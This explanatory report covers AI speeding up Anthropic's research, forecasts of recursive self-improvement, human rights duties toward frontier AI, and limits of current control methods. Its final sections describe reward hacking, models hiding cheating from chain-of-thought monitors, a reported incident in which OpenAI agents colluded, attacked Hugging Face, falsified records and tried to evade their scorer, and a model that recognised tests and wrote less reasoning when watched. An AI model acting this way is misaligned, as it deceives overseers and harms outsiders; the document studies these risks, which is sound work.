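The result also depends on models that the public has never used. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the trend. Such a jump is hard to interpret, and Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up at Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. But Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic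 using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a subjective estimate and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

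If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the overall rate is only 1.3 times the old one, AI alone, with the same share of the increase, would have raised the pace to about 1.24 times. The finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is much better supported than the claim that it has doubled the pace.

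In informal Slack polls, the employees themselves reported a far larger speedup, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. It had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in May, partly because of METR's own research on how badly people answer such questions.

Even if the employees are right, the company's research may not be 12 times as fast overall. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the research 12-fold and none of the rest. The overall speed-up is then 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/12), which is 2 when f is about 55 percent. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the overall speed-up would be only about 2.2, because the other 45 percent would take as long as before. To go much faster, the company would need AI to take on more kinds of work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

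METR was told that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there are signs fully autonomous work will soon matter more. It also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

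### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Rodriguez says the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time it reaches that threshold.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in its private version. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and the company thought it plausible that the speed-up had passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR said the public report understated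 the acceleration.

The estimates then rose. The documents Anthropic published with its models gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 for the later Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. On 9 November Anthropic said it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

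Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true. Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. That is a sensible way to use a warning threshold, since a warning is not much use after the harm has spread. But the announcement is therefore a forecast, and we should not count it as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

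Outsiders can do little to check either. METR admits that Anthropic's redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the acceleration is real, but it also means that the case for hiding evidence of the loop gets stronger as the loop becomes more dangerous.

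METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times and is not confident. We can't yet tell from the evidence whether r is above 1, because about a year of data that includes an uncertain doubling is compatible with either column of the table.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859. Two days later Wang wrote his post about the arrival of superintelligence, partly in response to the announcement, according to Common Dreams.

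Alpöge has published no proof that a person could read. A machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He released code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of a file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. An independent check began on the day of the announcement, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but the claim was still unverified a few days later. Until reviewers finish, the claim should carry little weight in either direction.

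OpenAI's September result on the equations for how fluids move is a better-supported example. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that mathematicians say the proof appears correct, although they have not fully vetted it. If it holds up, it will be hard to argue that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

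It would tell us less about superintelligence in general. A computer can check whether a proof is right, so a model can try millions of approaches and learn from each. A computer can't check a peace negotiation this way. AI research is in between, because a program can score a small experiment in minutes but a large training run takes weeks. By his own account, Alpöge also played an important role by choosing the promising approach, though Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

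### Why the forecasts differ so much

Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also says events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers in 2025 thought wildly fast. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Paul Christiano, who once headed safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it already has with mathematics.

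At the other end are Narayanan and Kapoor, who think in decades, and Prescod-Weinstein, who says superintelligence isn't coming at all.

Most of the early dates are for automating AI research, which is only a step towards superintelligence. How long the rest takes depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose superintelligence is 10 or 40 years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace has now doubled and stays there, the wait is 5 or 20 years. If the pace also doubles every year from now on, AI makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first year, four in the second, eight in the third and so on.

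| Distance at the old pace | Pace returns to normal | Pace stays at double | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 40 years | 40 years | 20 years | 4.3 years |

A 30-year error in the distance changes the date by 30 years in the first column but by less than two in the last. Two people who agree about how far AI still has to go can therefore give dates decades apart because they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. Arguments about what today's models cannot do have a large effect on the date in the first column and very little in the last.

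Recent surprises have mostly favoured the faster forecasts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. This is a reason to give the early dates more weight than a year ago, but only a weak reason to accept any particular date, since the extrapolations behind them would fail if r turned out to be below 1.

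### What each view implies for pace

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most harm from AI will arrive only as fast as people put it to use. Legislators would then have time to deal with it one field at a time, and the rights test should come first, with rules for the employers and police forces that use existing systems. Slowing the training of new models would add little safety. But if new models add almost nothing to research, a waiting period before they can be used in it would cause little delay, so people who hold that view have no strong reason to oppose one.

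If the pace has doubled and stays there, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. Their work may speed up too, but METR's evidence is about well-specified tasks, and judging whether a model is trustworthy is not one of them. Rules tied to the calendar would also fall behind, because as much progress would happen between annual reviews as used to happen in two years. It would make more sense to hold a review whenever capability has risen by a set amount.

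If the pace keeps doubling, any slowdown has to come early. In the 40-year example, a government that waited until AI had covered half the distance would have about 11 months left. It would probably also notice the acceleration late, because the company uses the models that show it internally before anyone outside has heard of them.

The easiest way to find out which of these is happening is to repeat METR's assessment at several laboratories and publish more of the evidence. If Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old pace in late 2027, the feedback loop is probably stabilizing. If the pace is closer to four times the old one, the loop is probably compounding, and one of the last years of slower progress will have passed while waiting for the answer.

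## What human rights law asks of states and developers

In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told governments that they already have a duty to protect people from frontier AI. He does not want them to wait until they know how near superintelligence is. No international court has ruled on superintelligence, so the best guide to whether states have this duty is how courts and treaty bodies have handled earlier dangers, such as toxic waste and climate change.

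### Türk's speech and letter

Türk (2026) spoke mostly about wars and repression in *HRC63*, his opening speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September. But he also said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He considers an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety and, at a minimum, independent verification and red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains.

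Turk did not describe the catastrophe he had in mind. His spokeswoman mentioned failures of critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. In February he still considered inequity, bias and discrimination AI's biggest risk to human rights, as Sharma (2026) reports in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*.

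No developer can give a cast-iron guarantee, so the demand, taken literally, would stop frontier AI until someone had a theory of why a system is safe. Supporters of prohibition want something close to this. Türk's letter to states and companies a week later was more practical. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he listed harms AI already causes, including discrimination, intrusive surveillance, disinformation and automated services that leave marginalised people further behind. He then argued that AI agents had increased the risks so much that they endangered every human right, including the rights to life, health, privacy and food.

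People depend on a few shared systems for most of their rights. The letter warned that whole communities could lose clean water, heating and financial services, according to El Balad's *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A long power cut would spoil food, stop dialysis machines and close the courts. An AI agent with access to the grid could cause a power cut without being superintelligent or hostile, so this part of Türk's case does not depend on the arguments about extinction.

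Türk asks companies to:

- strengthen their controls, including automated monitoring of how models behave
- share what they learn about safeguards and from safety incidents
- carry out human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights
- limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe

He asks the states that host these companies to:

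- make due diligence compulsory and hold companies accountable when they fall short
- have independent experts verify what agents can do, with access to models, documents and testing environments
- require companies to report serious incidents, and let an independent body investigate them at once
- keep identifiable people responsible for what agents do, and deny AI systems legal personality (the status that lets a company own property and be a party to a lawsuit)
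- negotiate rules with other states in forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets again in May 2027

Much of this resembles Amodei's three steps, which Türk welcomed, according to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). But Türk called the industry's own efforts "nowhere near sufficient". His limit on recursive self-improvement would last until the research was complete, whereas Amodei's waiting period would normally end after 60 to 90 days. For Türk's limit to work, somebody would have to decide how much self-improvement companies could still use and when the research was complete.

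Türk also wrote that no company should be able to "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". He complained, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, that humanity relies almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices. A plane passenger accepts a small risk in exchange for the journey. But if a laboratory in California lost control of a superintelligence and it killed everyone, the dead would include people who had no say in the laboratory's plans and no share in its profits, such as a farmer in Bangladesh who has never used a chatbot.

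Not every risk requires everyone's consent. States license drivers without asking pedestrians, but they also set speed limits, test drivers and require them to buy insurance. Türk wants public authorities to regulate AI in a similar way. He can't order them to, so his requests have legal force only where existing law supports them.

### Harms that already occur

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on the day of Türk's letter. The report describes AI systems that make sexualised fake images of women and girls, profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, or scan faces in public without consent.

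The committee concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. A worker wrongly flagged by software could lose her job without anyone having to justify the decision. She might want to complain but not know that software was involved. If she finds out, her employer may be unable to explain the result, and the developer's contract may pass liability to the employer.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law applies to AI mainly when someone puts a system to use, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or block it. The committee wants due diligence from the design stage, prior approval for high-risk systems and a single AI regulator. However, the UK's data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current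 legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

The committee also considered loss of control, citing the OpenAI incident in July as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. It proposes banning the development of very powerful AI that might evade effective human control, with the details left to a public consultation. Its press release doesn't mention the proposed ban, but the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has introduced a separate bill against superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, and private members' bills like this one rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

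In late November the government replied to the committee but did not commit to an AI bill or a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Rights organisations have often been suspicious of talk about extinction from AI. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) found a "brutal double irony" in the one-sentence warning about extinction, because some signatories were building the technology and could prevent the harm. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* says that groups worried about existential risk, some backed by billionaires, have too much influence on AI policy. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* points instead to algorithms that decide who lives and dies in Gaza and to the surveillance of journalists in Serbia.

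The suspicion is understandable, since executives would often rather discuss a possible catastrophe in ten years than a wrongful arrest last week, but many of the remedies are the same. An independent tester could catch both a hiring model that rejects women and an agent that attacks other companies' computers. Some organisations now address both kinds of harm. The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) discusses risks that cross borders and may be irreversible, and what leverage governments will have if major AI companies refuse to take part. In March 2026 The Elders (2026), a group of former leaders, joined AI experts and Nobel laureates in declaring that "a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens".

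### When an uncertain danger creates a duty

The Elders' sentence is close to existing law. Under the right to life, states have a positive obligation to protect people as well as a duty not to kill them. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right, and the UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor compliance with the covenant, explained it in General Comment 36, adopted in 2018.

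According to the Committee, states must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies. A state can violate the right to life even if nobody has died. It must also regulate companies on its territory whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives abroad. States need not take measures that would impose a disproportionate burden on them.

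General Comment 36 discusses nuclear weapons and climate change, so a danger to everyone can engage the right to life. It is harder to settle whether an AI catastrophe is "reasonably foreseeable", but a danger can be foreseeable without being likely. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as roughly the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate of a chance above 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, or a hundred times that limit. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit.

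The comparison is rough, because engineers can base industrial figures on records of past failures, while Hubinger's number is a personal judgement. Still, a government has a duty if it has no good reason to dismiss the frightening estimates, even if it does not believe them.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, inform the public about them and respond properly when people die. The case arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in April 1993, when waste buried the homes below the tip and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane in May 1991, and the court found that officials knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" and had failed to act.

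Two parts of the judgment make it easier to apply to AI. The duty covers any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", so a private laboratory would not be exempt. The explosion came almost two years after the warning, so "immediate" does not have to mean within days.

But a government could argue that the danger from superintelligence is still too uncertain to be "real". Chemists understand methane, and the experts had inspected the tip itself. There is no superintelligence to inspect yet, and AI researchers disagree about whether one would be dangerous.

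The court weakened that defence in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about criminals who had dumped and burned toxic waste near Naples for decades. Scientists could not say exactly how the pollution had affected each resident. The court held that this uncertainty did not excuse Italy, because a state's duty to protect life includes finding out how large a danger is.

The legal case for investigating frontier AI is therefore much stronger than the case for stopping it. A government has a reasonable defence if it sends competent inspectors into the laboratories and concludes in good faith that the risk is low, but a poor one if it never investigates. This supports Türk's requests for independent verification, incident reports and investigations, even if his fear of extinction turns out to be mistaken.

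Official warnings make it harder to claim ignorance of the danger. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI neared the ability to build itself without human control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the danger he described could arise partly from work done in Britain. Yet his government has just declined to promise a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, its own testing body, and developers still submit their models to it voluntarily.

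### Who could go to court

A duty protects people less if nobody can enforce it. The United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, have each ratified only one of the two main UN human rights covenants.

| | Covenant protecting life and privacy | Covenant protecting health and science | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified | Signed only | Not a party |
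| China | Signed only | Ratified | Not a party |
| United Kingdom | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified |

When the United States ratified the first covenant, it declared that people could not enforce its main rights directly in American courts. It has also long denied that the covenant protects people outside its territory. The US Constitution offers little help either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had left a four-year-old boy with his father despite repeated reports that the father was beating him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require the state to protect the boy from his father. An American who sued the federal government for failing to protect her from an AI company would face the same obstacle.

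The UN Human Rights Committee can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted the procedure, and none of the three countries in the table has. Even where a state has accepted it, the Committee may reject a complaint about a danger shared by millions. In 1996 it rejected a complaint from residents of French Polynesia about French nuclear tests because they had not shown that they were personally victims.

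A Briton would have a better chance but would probably have to go to the European Court in Strasbourg. The Human Rights Act lets people sue British public authorities for violating their rights, but it doesn't cover a government's failure to propose legislation, so a British court could not use it to make Burnham introduce an AI bill.

At the European Court of Human Rights, a claimant's best precedent would be *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the individual complaints because the four women had not shown that they faced unusually intense danger. But it let the association sue on behalf of people at risk, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, which also protects health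 and well-being. The court did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

The case resembles the problem of superintelligence because in both, many countries contribute to the danger, nobody can show in advance which individuals it will harm, and the people with most at stake may be too young to vote. Switzerland could not excuse itself on the grounds that it produces a small share of the world's emissions. The court asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and did not require proof that they would have prevented it. A European government would have the same difficulty justifying inaction by saying that China would build superintelligence anyway.

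The differences between the climate case and a case about AI are at least as important as the similarities. The judges could rely on a broad scientific consensus about warming and on targets that Switzerland had already accepted. There is no such consensus or set of accepted targets for AI. The court also stressed that it had adapted its rules specifically to climate change, so an association concerned about AI would have to persuade the court to extend them.

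Even if such a case succeeded, the judgment would bind only the European state that was sued. On the day it decided the Swiss case, the court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other countries. It found that the other 32 had no jurisdiction over the applicants, and that the applicants should have gone to the Portuguese courts first. A European therefore has very little chance of using human rights law against the governments with the most influence over the pace of AI.

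### What companies owe

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies wherever they operate. Companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm to people's rights, and should address any harm they cause. This responsibility remains even if a government fails to enforce human rights law, so an AI company can't excuse itself by saying that Congress has passed no rules.

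Under the principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Extinction would be the worst outcome on all three measures. Companies should begin due diligence as early as possible in a new activity. For a frontier model, that means before training, because a model can cause harm before its release. In June 2026 Türk's office published a report that applied states' obligations to the whole life of an AI system and made due diligence central, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

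The company in the earlier example, whose engineers see a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing control of their next model, can't meet its responsibility by reporting the figure and carrying on. It has to prevent the harm or reduce the risk, and if it can't do either, it should not train the model. The principles contain no exception for harm that a rival would have caused anyway. They also don't let a company make up for violating rights by doing good elsewhere, so a promise to cure cancer would not justify the risk.

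Applied strictly, these principles are tougher on AI companies than the treaties are. But they are not binding law, and nobody can sue a company solely for breaching them. Judges can still use them to interpret national law. UN News (2025) reports that courts in countries including Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States have found that companies can be held accountable for human rights abuses linked to their business.

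A Dutch climate case suggests how far judges might go. In 2021 a court in The Hague relied partly on the Guiding Principles when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. In November 2024 an appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but cancelled the order, because climate science did not give a specific percentage for a single company. The campaigners then appealed. If judges hesitate to set a rate for cutting emissions, which scientists can measure in tonnes, they will be even more reluctant to set one for AI progress.

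### The Council of Europe's treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation that set up the European Court of Human Rights, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that ratify it must have procedures for identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, taking into account how severe and probable the harm is. They must also consider whether certain uses of AI should be subject to a moratorium or a ban.

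The treaty is weakest where the survival test matters most. It doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Hugging Face attack should fall within that exception, since a test harmed outsiders. But a company that trained a much more powerful model in a sealed building could argue that the exception doesn't apply. States may also exempt activities that protect national security, and they have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

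Britain and the United States have signed the treaty, but it binds only states that have ratified it, and Britain has not done so. In the House of Lords in February 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones dismissed a minister's praise for the treaty as "fine words" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) urged the government to ratify it quickly in *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), and the parliamentary committee wants a timetable for ratification. The treaty did not create an international court where people could sue under it, so even after ratification they would have to rely on whatever remedies their own country provided.

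### Rights on the side of speed

Slowing AI down also affects people's rights. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a patient waiting for a treatment can appeal to the right to health and the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and an AI researcher whose project the government has stopped can appeal to the freedom to do research.

These rights do not entitle anyone to a particular cure by a set date. In *Hristozov v. Bulgaria* (2012), ten cancer patients challenged the authorities' refusal to let them use an experimental drug that no country had approved. The European Court found no violation, even though some of the patients had died by then. States can probably also make a company wait for evidence about an AI system that endangers everyone, since they can make dying patients wait for evidence about a drug that endangers only themselves.

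A government still has to justify what it restricts, and courts in many countries check this with a proportionality test. The restriction must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it must help achieve that aim. It must also be necessary, which means no milder measure would work as well. The benefit must also be large enough to justify the harm to people's rights.

Amodei's waiting period would pass this test fairly easily. A hospital could use a new model as soon as the company released it, and only the work of building more capable models would have to wait. The wait would affect patients indirectly, since they may get the next model later. The government would still have to show that someone would use the time to reduce the risk.

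The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is harder to defend. It would block even new models similar to those people have used since 2023 without a catastrophe. A court would want to know why a higher computing threshold, or safety tests for individual models, would not protect people equally well.

A ban limited to superintelligence would restrict much less than a broader one, because doctors and scientists could keep using less capable AI. Whether it is necessary depends on who is right in the dispute between MIRI and people like Huang. A milder rule would be enough if careful engineering could make superintelligence safe, but no milder rule would work as well if nobody could correct the first serious mistake. A ban that governments had to review every few years would also be easier to justify than a permanent one, because whether a ban is necessary depends on what researchers know at the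 time.

Much therefore depends on who has to prove their case when the evidence is uncertain. Normally the government has to justify a restriction. But in General Comment 25 (2020), the UN committee that monitors the covenant on health and science accepted a precautionary principle. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when harm may be unacceptable, such as when it threatens life or is serious and effectively irreversible. The committee also warned that precaution should not block scientific progress. A fair reading is that a government needs some credible evidence of danger before it restricts research, but less evidence when the harm would be permanent. There is already credible evidence of ordinary AI accidents, but the evidence that AI could cause extinction is mostly theoretical.

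American courts do not usually apply this test. They tend to uphold business regulations that have any rational basis, so they would probably uphold a waiting period unless they decided that training a model is a form of free speech.

### Whether the law limits speed

Human rights law sets no maximum speed for AI development. No treaty limits how fast a company can do its research, and no court has treated rapid progress as a violation in itself. *KlimaSeniorinnen* comes closest to such a limit. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights expected Switzerland to set a timetable for cutting emissions and to put a figure on how much it could still emit. This was possible because scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but nobody can calculate how much more capable AI can safely become.

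Human rights law requires states to find out about serious dangers, regulate the people who create them, inform the public and investigate accidents. Companies are expected to look for harm before they cause it. This work takes time. If a proper safety assessment takes four months and a company finishes a new model every three months, it has to slow down, hire more assessors or skip some assessments. A state that lets it skip them is failing in its duty, even though no law limits the company to three models a year.

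If AI keeps speeding up its own development, these duties will slow companies down more, unless assessment speeds up too. Hiring more assessors would help only if they had a method that worked. If no test could show that people could control a superintelligence, a state that took its duty to protect life seriously would have to forbid companies to build one. Whether such a test exists depends on how well today's methods of control work, which is a technical question rather than a legal one.

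## Whether today's methods can keep such systems under control

Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Companies have methods that make today's models mostly do what users ask. Whether those methods will work on much more capable models depends first on what training teaches a model to pursue.

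### How a model learns to chase the score

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots like ChatGPT possible. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that this program scores highly. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, so the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object without holding it.

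AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (Spider's Web, 2026) compares it to a pupil getting the test answers instead of learning the material.

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty software and gives each repair one point if it passes automated tests. Honest repairs pass 60 percent of the time, while cheats that only make the software look repaired pass 95 percent of the time. The model starts by cheating in 1 attempt out of 100. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average score, the ratio of cheats to honest repairs grows by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58, each round. The model cheats half the time after 10 rounds and 99 percent of the time after 20, but the developer sees only rising scores.

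Real training is less simple than this example, because developers improve their tests and training cannot reward a cheat that the model never tries. It is also unclear from the example whether the model has learned a narrow habit of cheating on software tests or a general tendency to get high scores by any means that work. Christiano thinks present methods produce the general tendency, which is much more dangerous because it could appear in situations where nobody has tested the model.

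### Why punishing cheats can hide them

The obvious remedy is to inspect the repairs and give no points for cheating. Suppose an inspector catches 90 percent of blatant cheats but only 20 percent of subtle ones.

| What the model does | Passes the tests | Inspector catches it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 60% | – | 0.60 |
| Obvious cheat | 95% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Subtle cheat | 95% | 20% | 0.76 |

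Training would now remove the obvious cheat and make the subtle one more common, because the subtle one still scores better than honest work. As the inspector caught fewer obvious cheats, the developer might conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Honest work would score better only if the inspector caught more than about 37 percent of the subtle cheats (1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.95). A more capable model can find subtler cheats, so inspectors have to improve as fast as the models do.

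Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a March 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker had one model monitor another's reasoning for cheating. The monitor caught 95 percent of the serious cheating, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the other model's actions. The team then penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, that model still cheated often but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

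Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, described the resulting dilemma in slides for a 2025 lecture. Models may learn to hide bad intentions if developers reward reasoning that looks good, but rewarding only the answers may let the reasoning drift into a dialect that people can't follow. Evans said people could still detect bad intentions in models' reasoning, and he wanted developers to preserve that ability. For now the best compromise is probably to monitor the reasoning without training on it, though developers would then give up one way to correct a model.

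### What the agents did in July

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of score-seeking outside a planned experiment. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

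OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their skill at cybersecurity tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

According to the investigators' summary, posted by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on every task. But they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate and studied how to alter those records. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

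They were trying to evade a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place, so the first cheat would have worked. Just expecting the check led them to turn a quick cheat into a long effort to hide it, much as in the table, but this time without any further training.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, which is evidence that they had not simply misunderstood their instructions. Some of them also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Saying that the agents want high scores is therefore a useful summary of their behaviour, but it does not fully explain their motives.

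At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong. Most of the tens of thousands of other agents never joined the discussion, so they shouldn't be counted as refusals. At the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents active on the message board took part.

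The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the records they evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, always on a small scale. Christiano says the agents then took over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and gave themselves high scores (El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026)). He sits on OpenAI's safety committee and is well placed to know, but the investigators did not examine these later events and no outsider has confirmed them.

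Google says that Gemini also broke into systems but stopped each time it identified them as real. If so, two leading models in roughly similar situations behaved very differently after detecting that they had gone too far. That is mildly encouraging because it suggests that developers' choices affect how far a fault goes, though no one can say which choices made the difference.

### Whether people can still watch the models

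Developers have two main ways to check a model: testing how it behaves and reading its reasoning. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, shows why the company finds its newer models harder to monitor. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in about half of cases, Astra detected that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez summarises the testers' findings for a general audience, so she leaves out details that might soften them.

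If a model passes 100 safety tests but recognises half of them as tests, only the other 50 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. With no failures in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3 percent for 100 tests and 6 percent for 50. Either rate would be far too high for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. To show that it fails less than once in a million actions, a model would need to pass about three million tests that it did not recognise. Testers would also need to know which tests it had recognised, which is harder to find out when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

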